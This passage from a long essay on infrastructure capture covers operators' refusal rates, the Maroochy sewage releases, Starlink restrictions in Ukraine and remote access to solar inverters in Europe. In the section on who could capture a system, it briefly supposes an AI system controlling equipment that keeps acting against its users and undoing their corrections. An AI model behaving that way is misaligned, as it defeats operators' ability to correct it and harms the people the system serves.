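People who work together hear the same explanation and watch each other's reactions. In the second row, a briefing persuades everyone half the time, and otherwise each person has a 10% chance of refusing. The average person still refuses 5% of the time, but the refusals now come in clusters. The smaller group's chance of at least one refusal hardly changes, while the larger group loses about half its advantage. An owner who doubles the staff but gives everyone the same misleading briefing therefore gains less than the formula implies.

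Spare staff reduce the effect of refusal even more. If any 36 of the 40 can do the job, the order fails only if at least five refuse, and the chance of that is 5% when people decide separately. The strikers at Haifa had this problem. Acting together helps in this case, though. With the half-and-half briefing from the second row, the chance rises to 19%. Sharp's insistence on organised refusal therefore makes sense, because a union can sometimes stop an order even when there are replacements, while one person can stop it only if nobody else can do the work.

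Screening can remove the check without reducing the headcount. An average refusal rate of 5% might mean that two of the 40 would always refuse and the other 38 never would. If the owner identifies those two and moves them to other jobs, the remaining 38 will all obey. In Saudi Arabia in 1956, according to Mitchell, the security department of the American-owned oil company Aramco identified the leaders of a general strike to the Saudi security forces. Afterwards the leaders were in prison or out of the country. Middle East Forum's *Why Iran’s Oil Workers Have Not Struck* argues that Iran's present government learned from 1979 and designed its energy sector to prevent another such strike, by fragmenting the workforce, restricting communication and using security forces to contain isolated stoppages quickly. The Forum is an advocacy think tank, so its account of the government's motives should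 be treated with some caution, but the methods it describes would all make refusal less effective. Screening is also easier in a small control centre, because the owner has to find only three obedient people instead of 40.

The formula needs a further correction when each person controls separate equipment. If a city has 40 substations, each with one operator, and all the operators are ordered to black out the city, one refusal keeps the lights on in only one district. If each operator has a 5% chance of refusing (q), two refuse on average and 38 stations go dark. If a single remote operator with the same q controls all 40 stations, the average is still 38, because there is a 95% chance that all of them go dark and a 5% chance that none do.

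The chance of a complete blackout, however, is 13% with 40 operators and 95% with one. A couple of surviving stations might keep a hospital supplied, but most of the city would be dark either way. Having more operators protects best against orders that require every operator to comply, such as a sequence in which each step depends on the one before.

Refusal can block good orders too. If all 40 people have to agree, and each mistakenly refuses a proper order once in 200 times, somebody will block about 18% of proper orders. Few owners could run a grid this way, especially when they have to disconnect some customers quickly to prevent a wider collapse. They would have good reason to train substitutes or let a supervisor overrule refusals, and both would weaken the check against bad orders. One compromise is to require a second person's approval for only the few most dangerous commands.

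### Refusing, reporting and quitting

An operator who objects to an order can refuse it, tell someone else about it, or leave the job. These responses work under different conditions, and remote operation affects each one differently.

An operator's refusal can check an order only if the operator is in the path of the order, is hard to replace, and understands what the order will do. Working remotely can make the last condition harder to meet. Someone who has worked at a substation for years probably knows which breaker feeds the hospital, while a remote operator may see only one number among hundreds on a screen. The operator also has to see the order before software sends the command, because afterward the operator can at best try to reverse it. If software both gives and executes the order without an operator, as an AI system might, there is no one to refuse it.

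Reporting can work even if the person who reports is easy to replace. If 39 people obey and one tells an outsider, the outsider may still be able to intervene. The original formula therefore fits reporting better than refusal when there are plenty of substitutes. With 40 potential witnesses who each have a 5% chance of speaking up, it gives an 87% chance of at least one report. But the witnesses may all believe the same misleading briefing, and an owner can screen out likely informants.

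A report also has to reach someone with the power to act in time. On the night before Kapp's coup, news that the brigade was marching gave the cabinet time to escape and organise resistance. Even the mistaken report from the smaller Polish plant helped, because it reached CERT Polska. Reporting helps much less against a blackout that one command can cause in seconds. It works better against slower abuses, such as a manager repeatedly cutting off one neighbourhood to punish it, as long as the manager does not also control the only channel for complaints.

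Quitting usually puts the least pressure on the owner, but it can work when the employer needs the person's skills and cannot replace them soon. When Brecht left the Chancellery to join the lawful government, Kapp lost an experienced official as well as the stamps. In an ordinary workplace, the people who resign in protest are often the ones who would have refused the next bad order, so the staff who remain are more likely to comply.

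Scarce experts, such as engineers who understand both control rooms and networks, have more influence than other staff when they refuse an order. But an automated site may run for months before its owner needs their help, and the equipment will have carried out the order long before then.

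## Capture and the number of operators

Capture is the use of control over a system without legitimate authority, or against the people it serves, when those people cannot promptly stop it. A manager who blacks out a district to punish it has captured the local grid, even if the order goes through the usual channel. A stranger who opens the same breakers from another country has also captured it. Capture does not depend on motive, so a captor may have good intentions.

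What counts as "promptly" depends on the system. A reasonable rule is that people stop a misuse promptly if they stop it before it has done most of its harm. That might allow days for a slow leak from a reservoir, but only minutes for a power cut at a hospital.

### Outages, monopolies and unpopular orders

To the people affected, capture can look just like an outage. In late 2024, severe weather damaged the transmission lines to a town in regional New South Wales, and less than a week later the backup generator overheated. Phone and internet services stopped, pharmacies lost refrigerated medicines, and some petrol stations could not pump fuel, according to the *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025) from Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre. Somebody who had captured the power system could have caused the same losses on purpose.

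A company can have a monopoly in a market without misusing the systems it runs. A town's only water company, for example, may charge too much without ever sending a harmful command to a pump. Monopoly still matters to capture because customers with no other supplier have fewer ways to escape misuse once it starts.

Regulatory capture is a different problem, despite the shared name. It occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Such a regulator may ignore warnings about a water company, but it doesn't operate the company's valves.

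Lawful orders are harder to distinguish from capture. During a shortage, a grid company may cut off one district for two hours to keep the whole network from collapsing. This is not capture, even though residents will dislike it and cannot stop it, because the company has the authority to do it and is protecting its customers as a group. If the company keeps cutting off the same district because the mayor criticised the government, that is capture even if the order is valid on paper, because the company is using the grid against people it serves. Disconnecting a customer for not paying is not capture, provided the customer knew the rule in advance and can appeal.

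### Who could do it

| Captor | Right to command the equipment | Whose help the captor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Yes, for the job | Nobody's, if one person can send the command alone |
| Owner | Yes | The operators', unless software sends the commands |
| Government acting through the owner | Depends on the law | The owner's, and then the operators' |
| Equipment maker | Usually only for maintenance | Its own staff's |
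| Intruder | None | Nobody's, or that of someone the intruder deceives |
| AI system | Whatever the owner has given it | Nobody's, once it can send commands |

Insiders already have access, so an owner's defences against strangers do little to stop them. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre considers contractors a particular weakness. They often get privileged access without the vetting and training permanent employees go through, and they move frequently between workplaces. After they leave, the company has little control over what they have kept.

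Owners and governments can usually act by giving ordinary orders, which look legitimate to the staff who receive them. The Australian centre warned in November 2025 that private companies may change the availability of key services for commercial, ideological or political reasons. Equipment makers with a maintenance connection can bypass the owner's staff.

An AI system that controls equipment may do harm by making a mistake. The centre expects AI agents, which act rather than only advise, to make some decisions that no trained operator would, and warns that small disruptions could then spread. If operators can reverse such a decision, it is a malfunction. Capture occurs when the system keeps acting against its users and undoing their corrections, or when somebody uses it to carry out orders that staff would have refused. Which of these is more likely depends on whose instructions the system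 follows.

### The Maroochy sewage releases

Between February and April 2000, Vitek Boden repeatedly interfered with the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He had worked for the contractor that installed its remote-control equipment, and the council had turned him down for a job. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023) reports that he released 800,000 litres of raw sewage, while Tofino Security's *Case Profile* puts the total at up to one million. The sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and flowed into a tidal canal. In November 2001 a court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

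Staff initially thought faults were the cause when pumps ran continually or switched off, stations raised too many alarms, and settings changed. In Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, a member of the team recalls that they eliminated one possible technical cause after another. Then, at about 11 one night, a systems engineer changing settings at the pumping stations saw that someone was changing them back. This went on for about half an hour, and the team realised a person was responsible. At one stage Boden had turned off every alarm in the system.

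This was capture because Boden used the pumps against the residents without having any authority over them. The interference continued for about two months. He falls somewhere between an insider and an intruder, since he had inside knowledge from his old job but not an insider's rights. The case also fits the Australian centre's warning about former contractors.

Boden worked alone and needed no operator's cooperation. On-site staff might have limited the spills by running pumps by hand, if the stations allowed it. They might not have found the cause any sooner, because looking at a stopped pump would not have shown them that a person had stopped it.

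### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces use Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX, for communications and to fly drones. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX, has said that their front line "would collapse immediately" if the service shut down completely, according to *Musk explained Starlink restrictions*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. SpaceX staff in California can disconnect a terminal in Ukraine, and the soldiers using it cannot reconnect it.

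Most public knowledge of the earliest major cut-off comes from one Reuters investigation, published in July 2025. Three people told Reuters that in September 2022, Elon Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). The engineer reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this," according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. Brovko's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off* reports that they deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and that artillery units that used Starlink to help them aim had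 difficulty. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, according to dev.ua's *Musk ordered hundreds of Ukrainian military Starlink terminals to be turned off*.

If Reuters is right, this was capture by an owner. Musk had legal control of the company, but he used the service against people who were relying on it in the middle of an operation, and they could not restore it. The Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) reports that he said he was worried about Russian escalation. That worry may have been sincere, and some people will think it justified the order, but a justified act can still be capture. A company may decline to take part in a war, but it can do so openly and with notice, so that its users have time to find another link.

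The next big dispute began on the night of 13 October 2026. Ukrainian units found that terminals lost their connection above speeds of about 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the equipment, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Pentagon refuses to probe Starlink, Starshield restrictions in Ukraine*. The limits affected Starshield, the military-grade version of the service, and hampered the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry tested backup channels while it consulted the United States, SpaceX and its NATO partners.

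Accounts of who ordered the Starshield restrictions conflicted. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, *Exclusive-Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). President Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official said that the president had never made such a request, and sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved at all, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Musk said that the US government controlled Starshield and set its limits, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that such decisions were up to SpaceX.

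Other reports suggest that the two acted together. The Telegraph's sources said that Musk took the idea to Trump, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump ordered Musk on 21 October to lift the limits, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*.

On 24 October, Musk justified restricting the commercial service by saying that Ukraine had broken the terms of use with offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" a week earlier. Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms. Musk described the commercial service as limited to "civilian or defensive use", but Silverman (2026) shows in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* that Starlink's website describes it as not designed or intended for offensive or defensive weaponry. That wording would rule out interceptor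 drones too. President Zelensky said the same day that both services were again working at the speeds Ukraine needed.

Whether October's limits counted as capture depends partly on who ordered them and why, and no independent investigation has established either. If SpaceX was enforcing terms its customer had broken, restricting the commercial service was like disconnecting someone who hasn't paid, although SpaceX gave no warning. A breach of those terms does not explain the limits on Starshield, which Musk says SpaceX does not control.

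If White House officials slowed Starshield to make Ukraine stop attacking refineries, a government captured a communications system through its owner, and the people relying on the system could not quickly stop it. Two Democratic senators wrote in a letter to Musk that the disruption lasted until 24 October and that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks on Ukraine in that time (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). A defender of the order could argue that the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer and may decide how its allies use it. That argument would be stronger if anyone in Washington had announced the limit and taken responsibility for it.

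Zelensky reported new disruptions on 12 November. The Kyiv Independent's *US Democrats direct Musk to preserve records on Ukraine's Starlink restriction* reports that SpaceX told Axios "There has been no change". This time the two sides disagreed about whether anyone had restricted the service. Nine senators from both parties had already asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the October limits, but the Associated Press reported in late October that he had referred the senators to the Air Force.

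### Cutting off a service under sanctions

In February 2026, SpaceX also used its control of Starlink to disconnect Russian troops. US sanctions bar Russia from buying or using the service, but its forces had obtained terminals and mounted some on attack drones, as Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*. SpaceX and Ukraine's government drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked the others. Many Russian units lost their connections. Ukrainian officers disagreed about how much this slowed Russian assaults, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*.

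SpaceX's disconnection of Russian troops was not capture, because the service was never meant for them, the law barred them from it, and Ukraine's government had helped to draw up the list. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connection, and one officer had to bring in another system for two combat positions. For these units it was closer to an outage, because SpaceX wasn't trying to disconnect them and they could get back online by registering.

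Sanctions can also harm the people a service is meant for. Suppose a government lawfully orders a pump manufacturer to stop dealing with a foreign city's water company. If the manufacturer stops selling spare parts, it has not used its remote control of the pumps, and the city has some time to find another supplier. If the order instead requires the manufacturer to switch off running pumps through its maintenance connection, the residents would lose their water at once, before they could get help from a court.

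Switching off the pumps would be capture even though the manufacturer had obeyed the law, because a government's authority over a company at home doesn't extend to another country's water supply. If the order left the pumps running and gave the city six months to replace the connection, the residents could protect themselves and the definition would no longer apply. The sanctioning government may reject the label, but the city still has to plan for the risk.

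### Do fewer operators make capture easier?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Misusing a system requires its operators to cooperate.
2. Remote operation reduces the number of operators who have to cooperate.
3. When fewer people are involved, it is less likely that one of them will refuse or expose the misuse.
4. No other safeguard fully replaces this check.

The conclusion is that remote operation makes capture easier. If Reuters described it correctly, the Starlink order of 2022 fits the argument well, because one person gave the order, a group of engineers in California carried it out, and the public did not hear about it for almost three years. But one disputed case can't establish a general claim, and there are serious objections to all four premises.

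### Intruders need no cooperation

Misuse does not always require operators to cooperate. A captor has to either win their cooperation or find a way around them. Boden needed nobody's help, and neither did the intruders who opened breakers in Ukraine in 2015 while the operators watched.

Remote control often lets an intruder act without a helper at the site. An intruder in another country may need only network access to open a substation breaker that accepts remote orders. The intruder would need a helper at the substation if someone there had turned the key so that the breaker works only by hand.

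With this correction, the argument supports the narrower claim that vulnerability to intruders depends on whether the equipment accepts remote commands, rather than on how many people work in the control room. The breakers at the Ukrainian companies would still have opened if twice as many operators had been at their screens.

### Captors can coerce or replace a crew

A large crew is a limited check on capture, because companies and governments can force it out or replace it, as happened at K3 and Haifa. A captor with soldiers does not need every worker's consent, so remote operation may remove less protection than one would expect from the number of jobs it cuts.

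But coercion also takes people, and it takes more of them when the sites are scattered. Suppose it takes one trained operator and two guards to seize a staffed substation and keep it running. Seizing 40 substations would then take 120 people, some of whom would probably reveal the plan beforehand. If three operators in one control centre run all 40, the same ratio of two guards to each operator means that seizing them would take only nine people.

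A single control centre is also easier to defend than 40 small buildings. Its owner can afford thick doors, cameras and a quick police response. These measures help against an armed gang, but not against the owner or a government that can give the owner orders.

Starlink is an extreme case of control moving away from the people on site. Ukrainian soldiers hold the terminals and have strong reasons to keep them working, but SpaceX can cut off their service without their cooperation. It needs only the cooperation of its own staff, who work on another continent and don't lose their own connection when they carry out the order.

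### More staff means more potential insiders

Each additional person with access might misuse it. To see how this compares with the benefit of having more people who might refuse, suppose that each operator has a 0.1% chance per year of deliberately causing a blackout alone. The figure is invented. The results for 40 substations depend heavily on how much each operator controls:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one incident in a year | Substations lost in an incident | Average substations lost per year |
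|---|---|---|---|
| 40 operators, each controlling one substation | 3.9% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Three remote operators, each controlling all 40 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.12 |
| 40 remote operators, each controlling all 40 | 3.9% | 40 | 1.6 |

A smaller team contains fewer potential insiders, but each of them can do more damage. Replacing 40 station operators with three remote ones makes an incident about 13 times less likely but triples the expected loss, because each incident blacks out the whole city.

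The worst arrangement is a large control room in which every operator can command every system alone. Each new hire is another person who could misuse the systems without needing anyone else's agreement. The political scientist Scott Sagan has made a similar point about extra guards at nuclear sites. More staff would help if a dangerous command required two operators to agree, or if colleagues could see it in time to stop it.

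The insider threat may be modest compared with others. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre lists no personnel risk among its five most plausible or five most damaging risks to Australian infrastructure. These rankings are weak evidence because they come from the centre's judgement rather than a count of incidents. The centre still considers insider risk serious enough to recommend monitoring contractors more closely.

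People outside the company can also expose a misuse. In October 2026, Ukrainian units noticed the speed limit within hours, without a tip from anyone at SpaceX. But they could see only what had happened to their connection. A month later, US senators were still asking who had authorised the limit, which an employee might have been able to tell them.

### A small team is easier to vet and record

A small, closely monitored team could well be safer against a dishonest employee than a large one that relies on colleagues to object. An owner can check the backgrounds of three operators much more thoroughly than those of 40, and software can record every command they send. The Australian centre recommends both measures for contractors, along with giving them only the access their work requires. By contrast, nobody watched the lone attendant in a 1950s substation, who also wrote the station's log.

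Vetting is less reliable when the work is remote. The centre describes state-sponsored impostors who used deepfakes (convincing artificial images and videos of people) to apply for remote jobs in IT and cyber security. In another case, impostors posed as an employee's senior managers in a video meeting. An operator who has met the managers only on a screen may find it harder to recognise a false order.

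Vetting and records do much less against a captor who owns the system, because the owner chooses the staff and keeps the records. Records can expose an owner only if someone outside the company can get them. SpaceX presumably has some record of the commands that limited Starshield. On 13 November the two senators were still asking Musk to preserve such records, and said the company had not explained who authorised the limits.

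Even if no other safeguard *fully* replaces refusal, capture does not necessarily become easier, because several partial replacements could together protect more than the check they replace. A utility might cut its operators from 40 to three, but also require two of them to approve dangerous commands, give its logs to an outside auditor and fit a manual lock at every substation. It would become easier to capture only if these measures added less protection than the cuts removed, which cannot be judged from the number of staff alone.

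That seems most likely when the captor is the owner or a government acting through it. Remote operation leaves fewer people who could refuse such a captor's orders. The owner also decides how many of the new safeguards to install and can often switch them off. With insiders and intruders, however, the owner usually wants to stop them and has good reason to spend money on it.

### What evidence would decide it

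The best test would follow utilities that moved their operators to a central site at different times, and count both attempted and successful misuse. It would need to include utilities that kept all their operators after the move, to separate the effect of distance from the effect of having fewer people. The argument would be much weaker if misuse by managers and insiders did not increase after staff cuts. It would also be weaker if past abuses had mostly been discovered through customers, records or auditors rather than colleagues.

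Refusals are hard to count, partly because an order that an operator quietly declines may leave no record. A utility could run simulator exercises that mix improper orders with ordinary ones, and compare operators working alone with those working in teams. Telling a 5% refusal rate from a 10% rate with reasonable confidence would take more than 400 trials in each group. People may refuse more readily in a simulator than when their jobs are at risk.

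The Starlink case may provide better evidence sooner. The two senators want SpaceX's records since 1 September, including its communications with the White House and the Defense Department, and gave the company until 30 November to respond. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and plan to open an investigation in January 2027, according to the Kyiv Independent. The most useful facts for the argument about the number of operators would be how many SpaceX employees had to act before the limits took effect, and whether any of them objected.

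## How much one remote party can switch off

The number of operators affects how easily somebody could misuse a system, but the harm also depends on how much equipment one party can command. Concentration of control is the capacity that one party can command at once, compared with the largest sudden loss the wider system can absorb:

concentration of control = capacity one party can command at once ÷ sudden loss the system can absorb

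If the result is above 1, that party can cause a loss the system isn't prepared for. Suppose a grid can absorb a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), about the output of three large nuclear reactors. A company that owns a single 1 GW power station scores 0.33. A company that owns no power stations, but whose software can switch off 6 GW of other people's generators, scores 2. A register of owners would list only the first company. Together, the Polish wind and solar farms attacked in December 2025 would have scored below 1, since the grid could have absorbed their loss.

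Solar inverters show how control can be more concentrated than ownership. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Europe had about 337 GW of solar power in 2024, 65% of it on roofs, so households, shops and warehouses own much of it. None of them owns enough to disturb the grid, but a single manufacturer may have remote access to the inverters on a very large number of their roofs.

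### How a manufacturer reaches a roof

Many of the public figures come from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, a report that the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe in April 2025. It describes three ways to control an inverter. An engineer on site can use its screen or plug in a laptop. A service company can connect remotely through a restricted link, which is common at large solar farms. On a small system, the inverter usually connects to the manufacturer's cloud service through the building's router or a SIM card.

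The manufacturer controls everyone else's access through the cloud service. An owner can usually see the output and use a few simple functions, and an installer can generally change settings only on systems it installed. The manufacturer can also start or stop the inverter, change its settings and replace its software. An update can change what the inverter will do weeks later, so cutting the connection after a harmful update might be too late.

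At solar farms larger than 1 megawatt, the manufacturer usually loses direct access once the farm is running. Commands then pass through the operator's control system, although the manufacturer still supplies updates. The manufacturer therefore tends to have the most access to the smallest systems, whose owners know least about security.

Remote access is useful for more than repairs and updates, because grid companies need some way to turn solar power down when the sun is strong and demand is low. In 2023, some Romanian solar panel owners disabled a voltage setting on their inverters to earn more, and the utilities could no longer reduce their output when the voltage rose too high.

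Evidence of deliberately hidden access is thin. DNV has found no direct evidence of an intentional back door in a solar inverter, but it notes that manufacturers often add a second means of communication, such as a mobile connection, and may not document it well. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) cites a Reuters report that US energy officials had found "rogue" communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. The two accounts could describe the same kind of hardware, since inspectors may disagree about whether an undocumented mobile connection is sabotage or careless engineering. According to DW, nobody is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

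### Where 3 GW and 10 GW come from

When a grid suddenly loses generation, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls. Operators keep a reserve that can quickly make up the difference. DNV chose 3 GW as its lower threshold because that is the control reserve required for the European grid. A bigger loss might exceed the reserve but would not necessarily cause a blackout.

DNV estimates that losing 10 GW, the higher threshold, would most likely start a cascading outage, in which each failure causes the next. An inverter has to disconnect if the frequency falls below 47.5 hertz or if the voltage stays too far from normal. If one party switches off enough inverters to push a region past those limits, inverters outside its control disconnect too. DNV says that the threshold probably varies between parts of the grid and that a more precise figure would take further research.

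The 3 GW and 10 GW figures mark different dangers, although people quote them as if they marked the same one. SolarPower Europe's summary warns of "significant implications" at 3 GW, where the guaranteed reserve runs out. Christoph Podewils, secretary general of the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), told DW that control of roughly 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruptions. A cascade might begin at around that level.

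The public evidence that losing 3 GW would cause serious trouble is weak. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped at the same time and the grid lost 2.66 GW. The frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to about 49.88, well above the level at which automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. DNV simulated inverter manipulation on a model from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and concluded that some scenarios could cause cascading failures. It kept the details confidential, which is reasonable for instructions on how to destabilise a grid, but outsiders therefore cannot check how many gigawatts those scenarios needed.

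The severity of a power loss depends on its speed as well as its size. DNV rates the loss of 3 to 10 GW as "minor" if it happens gradually and "moderate" if it is sudden, because a gradual loss gives the grid's other controls time to respond.

The public summary of the simulations also describes voltage as a greater concern than lost generation. Inverters can raise or lower the voltage by changing their reactive power, which delivers no usable energy. If a great many inverters alternated between the two in unison, the voltage swings could trip other equipment while the solar panels were still generating. A threshold based only on lost gigawatts would not account for this danger.

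### Which companies pass the thresholds

Data on each manufacturer's installed capacity are not readily available, so DNV used shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, about 350 GW in total. It assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of its devices. The table applies that assumption to the seven largest manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Home country | Shipped (GW) | Reachable at 70% (GW) | Multiple of the 3 GW reserve |
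|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 | 27 |
| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 | 13 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 | 7 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 | 6 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Growatt | China | 13 | 9 | 3 |

Six companies each exceed 10 GW, and three of them are not Chinese. DNV counts seven, but Growatt falls just below 10 GW in DNV's published shipment figures.

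A table of manufacturers also leaves out companies that control other firms' inverters. Solarman, a cloud service for managing solar systems, has access to roughly 200 GW of capacity, probably including many systems outside Europe. The security company Bitdefender found flaws that could have let someone take over any Solarman account.

### What the 168 GW claim leaves out

ESMC (2025), citing DNV, claimed in a press release on 30 April 2025 that Huawei and Sungrow "already control remote access to 168 GW" of solar capacity in Europe. That figure is the total capacity the two companies shipped in nine years (114 GW plus 54 GW). DNV did not conclude that they could remotely access all of it.

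A more realistic estimate removes the large farms, the devices with no internet connection, and the output that panels aren't producing at a given moment:

| Correction | Capacity left (GW) |
|---|---|
| Everything Huawei and Sungrow shipped | 168 |
| Rooftop systems only (65%) | 109 |
| Connected to the internet (70% of those) | 76 |
| Panels producing half their maximum | 38 |

The 65% is an average for Europe, and these two companies may sell a larger share to big solar farms. The last step assumes a bright day. On a dull winter afternoon, with panels at 5% of their maximum, less than 4 GW could be switched off, and at night none. Shipment figures also overstate how much capacity is on the grid. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had shipped more inverter capacity than Europe's total solar capacity in 2024, so some of the devices were presumably replacements or still in warehouses.

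Other corrections would raise the estimate. DNV calls its 70% figure conservative and thinks more than 90% of small systems are connected. Large solar farms still install the manufacturers' updates. Someone who wanted to cause a blackout could wait for a sunny midday.

Even the corrected 38 GW is almost 13 times the reserve. Huawei would account for about 26 GW and Sungrow for 12. The corrections make more difference to the smaller manufacturers. By the same arithmetic, only six manufacturers would pass 3 GW on a bright day, whereas SolarPower Europe's summary says that more than a dozen control significantly more than 3 GW. Only Huawei and Sungrow would pass 10 GW.

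ESMC represents manufacturers that would sell more inverters if Europe excluded Chinese ones. Its comparisons with nuclear power are also inconsistent. The press release equates 200 GW of solar today with more than 200 nuclear plants, but equates 400 GW in 2030 with the output of 150 to 200 plants. Only the second comparison seems to allow for nights and clouds.

Adding Huawei's and Sungrow's capacity assumes that they would act as one party. They are competitors, so they would do this only if the Chinese government could give orders to both. DNV points to Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. If the government is the party that matters, the sum should also include GoodWe, Growatt and the other Chinese manufacturers. ESMC's own figure for all Chinese-made inverters in Europe was over 200 GW.

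### Cutting the connection in Lithuania

Lithuania restricted remote access to inverters rather than removing them. Under its law, manufacturers from countries it considers high-risk, including China, may not remotely access their equipment at grid-connected solar and wind installations larger than 100 kilowatts. According to DNV, new installations had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026. Chinese companies may still sell inverters in Lithuania, although ESMC called the law a ban on inverters from China. A third-party service provider has to be involved in remote maintenance and updates.

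Experience in Germany suggests that generators can run for a time without their manufacturer. In March 2022, the wind turbine maker Nordex lost all communication with its customers' wind farms after an attack on its office systems. The farms kept running because Nordex did not operate them. But a farm that can run without its manufacturer for a few weeks will still eventually need it for a software update.

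Lithuania's law probably protects much better against a direct command to switch off than against a harmful update. The third-party company installs software that the manufacturer wrote, so it has to either trust the software or inspect it. DNV does not consider outside review of each update an effective barrier, because it is slow and expensive and can miss deliberately hidden code.

### Europe restricts the money

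The European Commission identified inverters as a high-risk dependency in December 2025, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). As a first step, it adopted interim guidance in April 2026 that bars EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, and it confirmed the decision on 4 May. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) lists the countries affected as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major source of renewable energy equipment.

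People can still import Chinese inverters and buy them with private or national money. But the EU finances a large part of the market. The European Investment Bank financed about a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026).

*EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, by the law firm CMS, sets out the exemptions. A current project with high-risk inverters could keep its EU funding if someone notified the Commission by 1 May 2026 and the project was ready for approval by 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no connection to its grid have until 15 April 2027. Owners who have already signed financing do not appear to have to replace their inverters unless they later refinance or extend the deal with EU-backed money. The notification date is uncertain. Világgazdaság's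 *Ezt jó, ha tudják a napelemesek* (2026) gives it as 1 September, and CMS noted that the Commission had not published its guidance in full.

Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time to phase out Chinese inverters. On 23 September, Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported that the Commission was keeping the November deadline. CursDeGuvernare.ro's *Comisia Europeană respinge apelurile de a amâna eliminarea treptată a invertoarelor electrice* adds that even the European Investment Bank had doubted whether other manufacturers could supply enough inverters at the required cost. The deadline has now passed. Világgazdaság reports that the Commission has promised some exemptions, for delays of more than a year or for pressing political or security reasons.

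Estimates of the effect of EU curbs on Chinese inverters vary widely. EU-made inverters cost 20–40% more than Chinese ones, which adds about 2% to the cost of a whole solar power system, according to *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, a June 2026 Reuters report by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney. The head of the Czech Solar Association, which has Huawei as a member, told Reuters that he expected installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next one to three years.

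The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which contacted more than 30 companies and associations, expects a much smaller effect. It forecasts 3% fewer solar and storage installations across the EU from 2027 to 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026), and at least 5% fewer in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Energy Global's *Wood Mackenzie*. By the end of 2027, factories outside the high-risk countries should be able to supply Europe with more than 150 GW of inverters a year, which is more than enough. However, buyers in Central and Eastern Europe complained that local availability did not match these figures.

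The funding rule will not reduce the existing concentration much. Abnett and colleagues point out that more than 200 GW of Chinese-made inverters remain in Europe's grid. They calculate that the rule affects at least 14 GW of new solar capacity a year, while Wood Mackenzie estimates just over 21 GW in four years, or about 5 GW a year. Europe has been installing more than 60 GW of solar a year, and Chinese companies supplied over 80% of the inverters shipped there in 2025. If these rates continued and every affected project switched to a non-Chinese supplier, Europe would still add very roughly 35 to 45 GW of Chinese inverters each year.

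### Naming countries or naming companies

Wider restrictions may come from a revised Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026. The draft would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns and classify the suppliers they control as high-risk. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), those suppliers would have lost access to EU funding and public contracts, and owners of critical infrastructure might have had to remove lawfully bought equipment.

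By the end of November, member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries as high-risk. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that individual Chinese manufacturers could still face restrictions. Governments feared that China would retaliate with trade restrictions, according to *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), a Russian account of a Politico story. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the law, objected that the EU could lose geopolitical influence by refusing even to name high-risk states. The law has not yet been adopted.

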